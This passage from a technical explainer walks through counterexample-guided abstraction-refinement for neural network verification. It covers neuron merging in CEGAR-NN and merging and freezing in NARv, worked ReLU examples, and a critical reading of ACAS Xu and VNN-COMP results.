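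The loop can also end early when the property is false. The claim that $y$ never exceeds 20 fails for the three-neuron network, since $y = 25$ at $(1, 0)$. If the solver returns $(1, 0)$ for the merged network, step 3 confirms the violation in the first round. But the solver may return any input that violates the claim in the merged network, such as $(0.5, 0)$, where the merged network gives 24 and the original only 12.5. The loop would then refine the merged network even though the claim is false.

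**What the solver must provide.** The loop treats the solver as a black box and needs three things from it:

- Its UNSAT answers must be correct, because nothing later in the loop checks them. A wrong SAT answer only costs time, since step 3 tests the counterexample.
- A SAT answer must come with an actual input.
- It must eventually answer every query.

Marabou meets these requirements, apart from rounding errors. Liu and colleagues also use Planet, another solver that always reaches an answer given enough time. An incomplete solver, which may return "unknown", is often faster. However, "unknown" gives neither a proof nor an input to guide the refinement, and the solver may still return it when no merges are left. Elboher and colleagues note that their method could then become incomplete too.

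### Where to start

Step 1 doesn't specify how far to merge. The simplest choice is to merge to saturation, which gives the smallest possible network, but its output may be so far above the original's that the loop needs many refinements.

As an alternative, Elboher and colleagues propose indicator-guided merging, which uses sample inputs to judge when the network has become too imprecise. The samples all satisfy $P$ and can be random or spread over the input region. The procedure merges one pair of neurons at a time and evaluates the new network on every sample. It stops when some sample violates the property or when no pairs are left.

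To choose the next pair, the procedure compares incoming weights. For neurons $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the same class, it computes

$$d(v_1, v_2) = \max_p |w(p, v_1) - w(p, v_2)|$$

and merges the pair with the smallest $d$. Every merge removes exactly one neuron, so the aim is to remove it at the lowest cost in precision. If two neurons have similar incoming weights, the maximum or minimum of the weights is close to both.

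Call the neurons of the three-neuron example $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Their incoming weights are $(1, -2)$, $(4, -1)$ and $(2, -3)$.

| Pair | Weight differences | $d$ | Increase in output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1, v_3$ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $v_2, v_3$ | 2 and 2 | 2 | 8 |
| $v_1, v_2$ | 3 and 1 | 3 | 15 |

The procedure merges $v_1$ and $v_3$, which is also the pair that raises the output least at $(1, 0)$. The two rankings agree here, but they can differ because $d$ leaves out the outgoing weights. If the outgoing weight of $v_1$ were 0.1 instead of 5, merging $v_1$ with $v_2$ would raise the output by only 0.3, while merging $v_2$ with $v_3$ would still raise it by 8. The procedure would still rank merging $v_2$ with $v_3$ ahead of merging $v_1$ with $v_2$.

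A preprocessed ACAS Xu network has about 25,000 pairs to compare at the start. Elboher and colleagues found that comparing them all takes negligible computation compared with running the solver, and suggest checking only a sample of the pairs if it ever becomes a problem.

The stopping rule is flawed because the procedure stops after a merge has made some sample $x$ violate the property, and it returns the network that includes this merge. Since $x$ satisfies $P$ and $\bar N(x) > c$, the query on that network is SAT, so the first solver call cannot prove the property.

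For the claim $y \le 35$ with the single sample $(1, 0)$, merging $v_1$ and $v_3$ gives an output of 30 at the sample, so the procedure continues. Merging the result with $v_2$ gives 48, so the procedure stops and returns the single-neuron network. The solver then returns a counterexample, which we could have predicted because 48 exceeds 35. Undoing the last merge before calling the solver would leave two neurons with a maximum output of 30, which proves the claim in one call. Liu and colleagues adopt the same stopping rule.

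The choice of samples also affects how much the procedure merges. If the only sample is $(0, 1)$, where every version of the network returns 0, the procedure finds no violation and keeps merging until no more merges are possible. If the original network already violates the property on a sample, that sample is a real counterexample and no merging is necessary.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Elboher and colleagues found that merging to saturation was almost always faster than indicator-guided merging, even though the latter starts with a network closer to the original.

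### Which merge to undo

When a counterexample $x_0$ turns out to be spurious, some merged neurons must differ from the original neurons they stand for, and the refinement should target the ones that matter. For each original neuron $v$ that is part of a merged neuron $\bar v$, Elboher and colleagues compute the score

$$\max_p |w(p, v) - \bar w(\bar p, \bar v)| \cdot |v(x_0) - \bar v(x_0)|,$$

where $\bar p$ is the neuron that stands for $p$ in the abstract network. One factor measures how much the merge changed the incoming weights, and the other how much it changed the neuron's value on this particular input. The procedure takes the neuron with the highest score out of its merged neuron and makes it a separate neuron again.

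We can now finish proving that $y \le 35$. The single merged neuron has incoming weights $(4, -1)$, and its value at the counterexample $(1, 0)$ is 4.

| Neuron | Value at (1, 0) | Value difference | Largest weight difference | Score | Maximum of $y$ if we split it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| $v_2$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| $v_3$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 |

The neuron $v_1$ has the highest score, so the procedure splits it off. The network becomes

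$$5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2) + 7\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2),$$

whose maximum for inputs between 0 and 1 is $5 + 28 = 33$, at $(1, 0)$. The solver returns UNSAT, which proves the claim for the original network using two neurons instead of three.

The last column shows that this was not the best choice, because splitting off $v_2$ would have lowered the maximum to 30. Its score is 0 because it has the same weights as the merged neuron. But $v_2$ is also why the merged weights are so large. Without it, the neuron that stands for $v_1$ and $v_3$ has weights $(2, -2)$ instead of $(4, -1)$. The score measures how far a neuron is from its merged neuron, but doesn't account for how much closer the remaining neurons would be to theirs after the split.

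The choice of which neuron to split off can add an extra round of refinement. For the claim $y \le 32$, splitting off $v_1$ isn't enough, because the maximum is still 33, and the next refinement restores the original network. Splitting off $v_2$ first would have proved the claim immediately. As future work, Elboher and colleagues suggest dividing a merged neuron into two groups of any size, instead of taking out one neuron at a time.

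The score has another weakness in deeper networks. If the previous layer has also been merged, $\bar w(\bar p, \bar v)$ is a sum of several original weights, but the score compares it with just one of them. Suppose a merged neuron stands for $p_1$ and $p_2$, and two inc neurons in the next layer have incoming weights (−2, −2) and (−1, −1) from them. Merging the two inc neurons gives an incoming weight of −2. The weight difference in the score is then zero for the first neuron, although its total incoming weight is −4. If every score is zero, the printed algorithm selects no neuron, so a tool needs a fallback.

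Liu and colleagues use a different score for a merge. They add up the values of the original neurons on the counterexample and take the difference from the merged neuron's value:

$$\Big|\sum_k v_k(x_0) - \bar v(x_0)\Big|.$$

As printed, this formula can miss a large error. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the three neurons have values 0, 1.5 and 0, and the single merged neuron has value 1.5, so the score is 0, yet the merge raised the output there from 4.5 to 18. The formula can also give a nonzero score to a harmless merge. Two identical neurons with value 4 merge without any error, but the score is $|8 - 4| = 4$. Summing $|v_k(x_0) - \bar v(x_0)|$ over the merged neurons would avoid both problems.

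### Removing the counterexample before calling the solver again

One refinement may not be enough to remove a counterexample. In the 2022 example by Elboher and colleagues, merging two pairs of neurons raises the output from −6 to 6. Undoing one merge lowers it only to 1, which would still violate an upper bound of 0.

In the original paper's procedure, the solver runs again after a refinement step even if the old counterexample still violates the property, so it might return the same input. Liu and colleagues instead keep undoing merges until $\bar N(x_0) \le c$ before calling the solver again. This always succeeds eventually, because $N(x_0) \le c$. The check requires one evaluation of the abstract network per refinement, which takes almost no time compared with a solver call. In the example with the claim $y \le 32$, one evaluation at $(1, 0)$ would show that the network with $v_1$ split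 off still returns 33.

An UNSAT answer requires a search of the whole input region, but a SAT answer needs only one counterexample, so a fast heuristic search for new counterexamples can replace some of the solver calls. In *CLEVEREST*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues sped up the loop with adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that make a network fail. They found that this testing substantially reduced the use of formal verification on the ACAS Xu networks.

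Spurious counterexamples can also guide a search that doesn't merge neurons. Many solvers keep every neuron but relax the ReLUs by replacing each with linear bounds, then split on individual neurons to regain precision. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also treats this search as a refinement loop. Its method finds the neurons whose relaxation errors contributed to the spurious counterexample and splits on those first.

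### Does the order of merging matter?

Undoing a merge is simple in the three-neuron network, which has only one hidden layer. With several layers, we have to define the refined network precisely.

Elboher and colleagues describe an abstract network by a partition, i.e. a division of the original neurons into groups, with one merged neuron for each group. They write that the order of the merges within a group does not matter and that the grouping alone determines the weights. Refinement divides one group in two and returns the abstract network for the new partition. They state that the refined network $\bar N'$ satisfies

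$$\bar N(x) \ge \bar N'(x) \ge N(x).$$

The right-hand inequality holds because $\bar N'$ comes from $N$ by merging. For the left-hand one, they argue that a single merge turns $\bar N'$ back into $\bar N$.

The grouping does determine the weights if only one layer has merges, as in the three-neuron network. But Liu and colleagues show that it is not enough if neighbouring layers both have merges. The smallest example has two hidden layers with two neurons each:

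$$h_1 = h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad g_1 = \text{ReLU}(h_1), \quad g_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2), \quad y = g_1 + g_2,$$

with $0 \le x \le 1$. The weights from $h_1$ to $g_1$ and $g_2$ are $(1, 0)$, and those from $h_2$ are $(0, 1)$. All four neurons are pos and inc, so we can merge $h_1$ with $h_2$ and $g_1$ with $g_2$.

If we merge the $g$ neurons first, the merged neuron takes the larger weight from each $h$ neuron, which is 1 for both $h_1$ and $h_2$. Merging the $h$ neurons then adds these weights to get 2. If we merge the $h$ neurons first, the merged neuron has a weight of $1 + 0 = 1$ to $g_1$ and $0 + 1 = 1$ to $g_2$. Merging the $g$ neurons then takes the maximum, which is 1.

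| Merges, in order | Weights between the layers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | $2x$ |
| $g$ neurons only | 1 and 1 | $4x$ |
| $g$ neurons, then $h$ neurons | 2 | $4x$ |
| $h$ neurons, then $g$ neurons | 1 | $2x$ |

The last two rows have the same partition but different networks. In Liu and colleagues' example, the weights $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ give a merged weight of 5 or 4, depending on the order.

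The difference arises because a sum of maxima is at least as large as a maximum of sums:

$$\sum_{k \in K} \max_{j \in J} w(k, j) \;\ge\; \max_{j \in J} \sum_{k \in K} w(k, j),$$

where $K$ is a group in one layer and $J$ a group of inc neurons in the next. Merging the later layer first gives the left-hand side, and merging the earlier layer first gives the right-hand side. For dec neurons the maxima become minima and the inequality reverses. So if we merge the layers from first to last, we get the tightest abstract network for a given partition.

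### What order dependence breaks

The following consequences are derived from the merge rule and do not come from the papers.

UNSAT answers remain sound after refinement if the tool builds each refined network by merging neurons of the original in some order. For a group $J$ of inc neurons, the over-approximation needs only that the merged weight from each group $K$ is at least the maximum of sums above (for dec neurons, at most the corresponding minimum). Every order of merging satisfies this condition. A merged inc neuron is then at least as large as each neuron it replaces, as in the argument for a single merge.

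**A refinement can make the network worse.** The network in which we merged the $h$ neurons first has output $2x$, which is exact and proves that $y \le 3$. If we restore $h_1$ and $h_2$ but keep $g_1$ and $g_2$ merged, the merge rule gives weights of 1 and 1. The output is then $4x$, which reaches 4 and no longer proves the claim. The refined network has more neurons and a larger error, which contradicts $\bar N(x) \ge \bar N'(x)$. The argument for that inequality fails because merging $h_1$ and $h_2$ again gives $4x$, not the original $2x$.

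The loop still terminates because the number of neurons grows at each step. But it may lose precision, and an input that an earlier refinement ruled out could reappear as a counterexample.

Computing the weights in a fixed order restores the guarantee. The tool always computes them as if it had merged the last hidden layer first and worked backwards, so every weight into an inc neuron is a sum of maxima. Dividing a group of inc neurons then leaves the total of its outgoing weights unchanged, because those are sums over its members. Its incoming weights can only fall, because the maxima run over fewer neurons. For dec neurons, the incoming weights can only rise. Either change can only lower the output, so both inequalities hold whichever group we divide.

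Elboher and colleagues' formula for a group's incoming weights fits this backward order, since it takes maxima over the weights from neurons that "ha[ve] not been abstracted yet". But their indicator-guided procedure chooses pairs of neurons from any layer, so it need not follow that order. Working backwards produces a looser network. In the two-layer example, it gives $4x$ instead of $2x$.

### The dependency graph

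Liu and colleagues instead list the merges in the order the tool made them, and let the tool undo a merge only if no remaining merge depends on it.

Reversing a merge out of order isn't well defined. In the network with output $2x$, the merged $h$ neuron has a weight of 1 to the merged $g$ neuron. If we restored $h_1$ and $h_2$ first, we would have to choose how to split this weight between them. Giving 1 to $h_1$ and 0 to $h_2$ preserves the total, but the output becomes $2h_1$ instead of the original $h_1 + h_2$. In a larger network where $h_2$ can exceed $h_1$, this output could be too low, and the solver could return a false proof.

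In their definition, a merge of two neurons $v$ and $v'$ in layer $k$ depends on

- every merge that produced $v$ or $v'$, if either is itself a merged neuron, and
- every earlier merge in layer $k - 1$ or layer $k + 1$.

The dependency graph has one node for each merge and an arrow from each merge to every merge it depends on. Liu and colleagues also delete neurons by freezing them at a constant, and the graph has a further rule for those steps. They prove that if no arrow points to a merge, undoing it gives a network $\bar N'$ with $\bar N(x) \ge \bar N'(x) \ge N(x)$.

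The reason is that such a merge could have come last. Later merges that don't depend on it involve other neurons, in layers where they affect none of the same weights. We can therefore move it to the end of the list without changing the final network, and undoing it then takes us back one step. The network before that step is an over-approximation of $N$, and the merge can only have raised its output.

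Suppose a tool makes four merges in this order:

| Merge | Layer | Neurons | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $p_1$ and $p_2$ | nothing |
| B | 2 | $q_1$ and $q_2$ | A |
| C | 4 | $r_1$ and $r_2$ | nothing |
| D | 1 | the result of A, and $p_3$ | A and B |

The tool can undo C at any time, because C has no merges in the neighbouring layers. It must undo the other three in the order D, B, A, starting with D because no other merge depends on it.

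In a single hidden layer, this means undoing the most recent merge of a group first. Suppose the tool used the weight differences to order its merges in the three-neuron network, merging $v_1$ with $v_3$ and then the result with $v_2$. Undoing the last merge splits off $v_2$ and gives a maximum of 30. This is the refinement that the score of Elboher and colleagues missed. If the tool had instead merged $v_2$ with $v_3$ first and added $v_1$ last, undoing the last merge would give a maximum of 33. Undoing merges in reverse works well when the tool made the least harmful merges first, because the most harmful ones are then undone first.

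The restriction becomes severe if the tool merges whole layers from last to first. In an ACAS Xu network, each merge in the fifth hidden layer then depends on every merge in the sixth, each merge in the fourth on every merge in the fifth, and so on. To undo a single merge in the last hidden layer, the tool would first have to undo every merge in the other five, which could bring back nearly 1,000 neurons. Soundness doesn't require this, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition. If the tool merges in this order and recomputes the weights from the partition as sums of maxima (minima for dec neurons), it can divide any group in any layer and both inequalities still hold.

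## Is the smaller network faster to verify than the original?

Merging neurons makes each solver call faster but may require many calls, so only experiments can show whether it saves time overall. Elboher and colleagues compared CEGAR-NN with running the same solver, Marabou, directly on the original network. CEGAR-NN did clearly better on one set of ACAS Xu queries. On another set, it was much faster on most queries but solved fewer overall.

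Every run had a 20-hour limit per query. The times below are Marabou's total solving time over all rounds of refinement. They exclude the time CEGAR-NN spends in Python preprocessing the network, merging neurons and undoing merges.

### Choosing a starting network

Elboher and colleagues first ran CEGAR-NN twice on each query, once starting from a network merged to saturation and once from a network produced by indicator-guided merging. Saturation almost always did better, so they used it in the main comparison.

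Elboher and colleagues had expected the opposite. They tentatively suggest that Marabou solves very small networks so quickly that the extra rounds of refinement add little time. The flawed stopping rule of the indicator-guided procedure, which can waste the first solver call, may also contribute. They limit their conclusion to the ACAS Xu networks.

### Merging against plain Marabou

| | 90 safety queries | 900 robustness queries |
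|---|---|---|
| Queries solved, plain Marabou | 35 | 893 |
| Queries solved, with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, plain Marabou | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time, with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the final network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The medians cover only the queries that both tools solved. The average sizes cover all queries that CEGAR-NN solved.

The safety queries check two properties on each of the 45 networks. Elboher and colleagues chose the properties from the list used by Katz and colleagues, concentrating on those that require clear-of-conflict when the intruder is distant. Marabou with merging solved 23 more queries than plain Marabou and cut the median time from 17.7 hours to 17 minutes, a factor of about 60.

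The baseline looks slow, though. Katz and colleagues had already checked the clear-of-conflict threshold property on 41 of the 45 networks with the older solver Reluplex, taking an average of 2.7 hours per network. If this was one of the two properties, plain Marabou solved it on at most 35 networks, fewer than Reluplex did. Hardware or solver settings may explain the difference. Merging might have a smaller lead over a better-tuned solver.

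The robustness queries are the runner-up queries with $\delta = 0.1$, posed at 20 input points for each network. Merging was about 580 times faster at the median, but it failed on 95 queries, compared with 7 for plain Marabou.

Merging may have been so fast on most of these queries because of how Elboher and colleagues chose the points. At each point the winner scored far below the runner-up, so merging can raise the output a long way before it produces a spurious counterexample, and even a very coarse network may be enough for a proof. If the gap is small somewhere in the box, CEGAR-NN has to undo many merges and solve a new query after each refinement, while plain Marabou solves only one. This explanation is a guess, because Elboher and colleagues do not break down the 95 failures.

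### What the medians leave out

A median over jointly solved queries ignores every query that only one tool could solve. In the two experiments this works in opposite directions.

For the safety queries, the median understates the benefit of merging because it excludes at least 23 queries that CEGAR-NN solved and plain Marabou did not. Plain Marabou solved fewer than half of the 90 queries, so its median over all of them would be the 20-hour limit.

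The time limit also affects the number of solved queries. Plain Marabou took at least 17.7 hours on half of the shared safety queries, so it would have solved far fewer with a slightly shorter limit. It might have solved more with a longer one.

For robustness, merging neurons reduced the number of queries solved. Plain Marabou solved all 805 queries that CEGAR-NN solved and 88 more. A median over all 900 queries would hardly show this difference, because CEGAR-NN failed on only 95 of them.

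CEGAR-NN may still take longer in total, because it failed on more queries. Saving 15 seconds on each of 805 queries would come to about 3.4 hours, which is less than a single 20-hour timeout. The real saving may be larger, since plain Marabou probably took much longer than 15 seconds on some of the 805, but Elboher and colleagues do not give total times. If every failure ran to the limit, CEGAR-NN spent 1,900 hours on its 95 failures and plain Marabou spent 140 hours on its 7.

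With a second processor, we could get most of the benefit without this drawback by running both tools side by side and stopping when either one answers. This would have solved the same 893 robustness queries as plain Marabou, most of them much sooner, and at least 58 of the safety queries.

The median of 0.026 seconds covers only Marabou's solving time. Preprocessing and merging the network in Python could easily take longer than that, so the speed-up a user would see on the easiest queries is probably less than 580-fold.

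Plain Marabou does not merge neurons, so a disagreement on queries that both tools solved could reveal a wrong UNSAT answer caused by an unsound merge in the first hidden layer. Elboher and colleagues do not report whether the answers agreed. For the safety queries that only CEGAR-NN solved, there is no second answer to check against.

### Why the final network can be larger than the original

Elboher and colleagues count input and output neurons in network size, so an original ACAS Xu network has 310 neurons. Merging its neurons until no further merges are possible leaves at most 30.

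On the robustness queries, the network on which verification finished had 104.4 neurons on average, 66% fewer than the original. This is still more than three times the size of a saturated network, so some queries must have needed many refinements. The very short median time suggests that many others needed few or none.

In the safety queries, the final networks had an average of 385 neurons, 24% more than the original. They can be larger than the original because refinement works back toward the preprocessed network, which has up to 1,200 hidden neurons. The average final size is only about a third of that maximum.

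In the comparison of starting networks, the saturation runs that finished had an average final size of 268.8, a reduction of 13%. The safety comparison also started from saturation, so the gap between 268.8 and 385 is presumably due to a different selection of queries. Elboher and colleagues do not list the queries they used to compare the starting networks.

Elboher and colleagues call the 13% reduction highly beneficial because verification becomes exponentially harder as networks grow. But in the safety experiments, CEGAR-NN beat plain Marabou even though its final networks were larger on average, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. The researchers suggest that these networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

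The preprocessing may be another reason. All copies of a neuron start with the same incoming weights, so in the fully restored network they have the same weighted sum and are either all active or all inactive. The 1,200 neurons thus allow no more combinations of active and inactive states than the original 300. In a partly merged network, some of the 385 neurons may likewise be copies that always share a state, so the solver has more variables to handle but not necessarily more cases to search.

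The averages and medians also cover different queries. The average of 385 neurons includes safety queries that plain Marabou could not solve, which are probably harder, while the median of 1,045 seconds excludes them. We therefore cannot conclude that a typical 385-neuron network took 17 minutes to verify.

### The same tool in later papers

Two later papers used CEGAR-NN as a baseline for new variants. Both limited each query to two hours instead of 20 and ran on a single core of an Intel Xeon Gold 6130.

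| Source | Queries | Time limit | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues, original paper | 900 robustness | 20 hours | 95 |
| Elboher and colleagues (2022) | 900 robustness | 2 hours | 116 |
| *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* | 900 robustness | 2 hours | 501 |
| Elboher and colleagues, original paper | 90 safety | 20 hours | 32 |
| Elboher and colleagues (2022) | 180 safety | 2 hours | 9 |

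The original and 2022 robustness results are consistent. Cutting the time limit by a factor of ten raised the number of unsolved queries only from 95 to 116. This suggests that CEGAR-NN usually solves a robustness query within two hours or not at all, although the original paper does not state its hardware.

The safety results are harder to compare. In 2022 only 5% of the queries timed out, compared with 36% in the original evaluation, despite the shorter time limit. But the 2022 experiment used four unspecified properties instead of the original two, so its queries may have been easier. Improvements to Marabou could also have reduced the timeouts.

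*Tighter Abstract Queries* reports 501 timeouts, more than four times as many as the 2022 paper, with the same time limit and processor model. It describes its benchmark as the 20 robustness properties from the original paper, and its code for merging and splitting neurons comes from the 2022 release. Neither paper explains the difference.

The table in *Tighter Abstract Queries* contains counting errors, but they are too small to explain the gap of several hundred queries. The 501 timeouts and 397 finished queries add up to 898, not 900, and the timeouts listed for CEGAR-NN on all benchmarks add up to 1,586, not the printed 1,506.

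Another result in the same paper suggests that the low number of solved queries was not a misprint. The paper's new method tightens the property using bounds on the outputs of the two networks, and it reduces to CEGAR-NN if the bounds are too loose. With the loosest bounds tested, it also finished 397 queries. Another 463 timed out in that run, and the remaining 40 are unaccounted for.

There are at least three possible explanations:

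- **The queries may differ.** The original paper asks only whether the runner-up can overtake the winner. *Tighter Abstract Queries* describes robustness as keeping the same classification throughout the box, which involves all four other advisories. If its queries encoded this stronger property, they would be harder to prove.
- **The refinement settings may differ.** CEGAR-NN can start from different networks and can undo one merge or several before calling the solver again. Neither paper gives these settings for its baseline in full.
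- **The solver may differ.** Neither paper states which version of Marabou it used. A newer version would normally be faster, but a change in its default settings could slow down particular queries.

Comparing the time per query of both released versions on the same queries would probably settle the matter. Until then, CEGAR-NN's failure rate on these 900 queries at a two-hour limit could be 13% or 56%, depending on the setup. This matters for judging the variants, because it is much easier to improve on 501 timeouts than on 116.

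*Tighter Abstract Queries* also tested CEGAR-NN on three networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. These networks have 784 inputs instead of five, and each query had a time limit of three days. The queries tested robustness around 30 test images, with $\delta$ between 0.001 and 0.1. Before verifying a query, the researchers tried 10,000 random points in the box and discarded the query if the network misclassified any of them.

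| Hidden neurons | Hidden layers | Finished | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 5 | 396 | 268 |
| 320 | 6 | 230 | 716 |
| 224 | 15 | 595 | 101 |

The tool timed out on 76% of the queries for the network with 320 hidden neurons, but on 15% for the one with 224. As with ACAS Xu, the number of neurons alone does not predict how hard a network is to verify.

Neither later paper ran plain Marabou alongside CEGAR-NN, so their results show whether a variant improves on merging, but not whether merging still improves on verifying the original network directly. That comparison may have changed since the original evaluation, because Marabou has gained better splitting heuristics and other enhancements.

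### ACAS Xu in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020, runs verification tools on the same queries and on cloud machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an ACAS Xu benchmark of 186 queries. Four of the original properties apply to all 45 networks, and the other six to one network each.

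Each query has a 116-second limit, which keeps the benchmark within the competition's six-hour cap. Kaulen and colleagues note that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 edition kept the 186 queries and the six-hour total.

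A tool that exceeds the competition's two-minute limit scores nothing for that query, though the limit is not a measured solving time. It still shows how much expectations have changed since the original evaluation, which allowed 20 hours. Even with merging, at least half of the safety queries that both tools solved took 1,045 seconds or more, about nine times the competition's limit. The hardware also differs. Most entrants in 2026 chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card (GPU), whereas the later CEGAR-NN experiments used a single processor core.

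In both editions, a correct answer earned 10 points whether it took one second or 100, so the final ranking does not show which tool is fastest on ACAS Xu.

ACAS Xu is now a small benchmark, with about 13,000 parameters per network, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who proposed another benchmark for the 2025 competition, argue that many existing queries are too easy or too hard to tell modern tools apart. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Li and Nguyen start from ACAS Xu and other queries and rewrite the networks to be harder to verify without changing the function they compute. They do this by making neurons that are always active or always inactive uncertain, which is further evidence that difficulty depends on more than a network's size.

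All seven tools in the 2025 competition and all 13 in 2026 entered the ACAS Xu benchmark. The developers' descriptions of these tools do not mention merging neurons. Marabou did not compete in either year, although its team proposed one of the 2025 benchmarks.

α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on a GPU with case splits, won in both years. Other tools split the input region, either instead of splitting neurons or in addition to it. PyRAT, which came third both times, uses input splitting on smaller networks. It divides the box of allowed inputs into smaller boxes and computes bounds for each. Within a smaller box, more neurons are certain to be always active or always inactive, so the bounds are tighter.

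Input splitting works well on ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs. It also makes merging less useful, because computing bounds for 300 neurons is already fast and a GPU can process many input boxes at once. Merging would make each computation slightly faster but the bounds looser, so the tool might need more boxes.

Some entrants refine an approximation step by step, but they keep all the neurons. NNV, developed at Vanderbilt University, first searches for counterexamples by simulation. If it finds none, it computes a coarse over-approximation of the outputs the network can produce. If this does not prove the property, it tries a more precise approximation and then, where possible, an exact calculation.

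## Can neurons be deleted as well as merged?

CEGAR-NN begins by making the network up to four times larger, and merging two neurons with very different weights can raise the output a lot. Liu and colleagues reduce both problems with NARv (network abstraction-refinement for verification). NARv at most doubles the network during preprocessing, and it can delete neurons as well as merge them. Their paper dates from 2022, with a journal version in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in 2024.

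### Two classes instead of four

The proof that merging is sound does not use the pos and neg labels, so NARv makes at most two copies of each hidden neuron. It does this in a single backward pass from the output. For a neuron $q$ in the next layer, let $s(q)$ be 1 if $q$ is inc and −1 if it is dec. The inc copy of a neuron $v$ keeps the outgoing edges with $w(v,q)\,s(q) > 0$, and the dec copy keeps those with $w(v,q)\,s(q) < 0$.

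The neuron in the earlier example has an edge of weight 2 to an inc neuron, one of weight 4 to a dec neuron and one of weight −1 to another inc neuron. CEGAR-NN replaces it with three neurons, while Liu and colleagues use two. The products $w \cdot s$ are 2, −4 and −1, so the inc copy gets the edge of weight 2 and the dec copy gets the other two edges.

The dec copy now has one positive and one negative outgoing edge, which CEGAR-NN's classes would not allow. This is not a problem, because the sign of an edge still depends only on whether the two neurons it joins have the same label. If two dec neurons merge, their weights to any given $q$ have the same sign, so the sum has that sign too.

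The coarser classes don't reduce precision at this stage either. All copies of a neuron have the same incoming weights and bias, so merging two of them is exact. Merging every pos copy in CEGAR-NN's preprocessed network with the neg copy of the same neuron and label would produce NARv's preprocessed network. CEGAR-NN can't make those merges because it never merges across its four classes.

For ACAS Xu, the 300 hidden neurons become at most 600 instead of 1,200. NARv still has to remove up to half of them before the network is smaller than the original.

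### Replacing a neuron with a constant

Suppose we know limits on a neuron's value that hold for every input allowed by $P$. If the neuron is inc, setting it permanently to its upper limit can only raise the network's output. If it is dec, setting it to its lower limit does the same. Liu and colleagues call this freezing. It removes all the incoming edges of the neuron $v$ and replaces its bias with

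$$\bar b(v) = \begin{cases} \text{ub}(v) & \text{if } v \text{ is inc} \\ \text{lb}(v) & \text{if } v \text{ is dec,} \end{cases}$$

where $\text{ub}(v)$ and $\text{lb}(v)$ are the upper and lower limits. A constant doesn't need a neuron, so a further step, which they call Propagate, folds it into the biases of the next layer:

$$b'(q) = b(q) + w(v,q)\,\bar b(v).$$

The tool can then delete $v$. Folding doesn't change the output, so any error comes from the freezing.

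Their example compares the two operations on a pair of inc neurons, $v_1$ and $v_2$. A network that fits all their numbers is

$$y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1) + \text{ReLU}(4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2),$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1. At $(1, 1)$ the neurons have values 1 and 3, so $y = 5$. Merging them gives incoming weights $(4, -1)$, a bias of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the output rises to 15. Freezing uses the fact that $v_1$ always lies between 0 and 2. It replaces $v_1$ with 2, which adds $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ to the output's bias, and the output at $(1, 1)$ is $4 + 3 = 7$.

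| Network | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (0, 1) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| merged: $3\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2 + 2)$ | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| $v_1$ frozen: $4 + \text{ReLU}(4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2)$ | 7 | 4 | 10 |

Freezing doesn't always give a lower output than the merge. At $(0, 1)$, $v_1$ is 0, so fixing it at 2 raises the output more than the merge does. But $v_1$ and $v_2$ both reach their highest values at $(1, 0)$, so the frozen network has the same maximum as the original, and verifying it is enough to prove any upper bound that the original satisfies.

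The same is true of the earlier three-neuron network. None of its merged versions could prove that $y$ never exceeds 28. Freezing all three neurons leaves the constant $5 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 2 = 25$, which is the exact maximum of $y$. The solver then has no neurons to examine.

Freezing every neuron reduces the method to ordinary bound propagation, which gives a loose bound if the neurons peak at different inputs. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is always 1 for $0 \le x \le 1$, but freezing both neurons gives 2. Freezing only some neurons lets the solver keep an exact encoding of those where the difference matters.

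Freezing depends on the input box, while the merge rule uses only the weights. In a narrow box, a neuron's limits are close together, so fixing it at one of them changes little. If a neuron is inactive throughout the box, both limits are 0, and freezing deletes it without error.

Freezing also avoids the problem with negative inputs in the first hidden layer, because it needs only correct limits on the neuron, whatever the sign of its inputs. Liu and colleagues expect their approach to work for any activation function that never decreases, such as sigmoid and tanh, though they tested only ReLU. This is right for freezing, but merging in a tanh network would first need the shift that makes its values non-negative.

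### Why one round of bounds is enough

Abstracting one layer changes the values in the layers after it, so their limits may no longer hold. A tool could recompute all the limits before each freeze, but this is slow when it removes hundreds of neurons. Working strictly from the last layer to the first would avoid the recomputation, because the layers before the current one are still unchanged, but it would restrict which neurons the tool can remove next.

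Liu and colleagues show that neither is necessary. NARv computes the limits once, on the network before any merging or freezing, and uses them throughout, even where they no longer hold. A small example (not from their paper) shows why this might go wrong and why it doesn't. Let $0 \le x \le 1$ and

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 - x), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \quad y = g.$$

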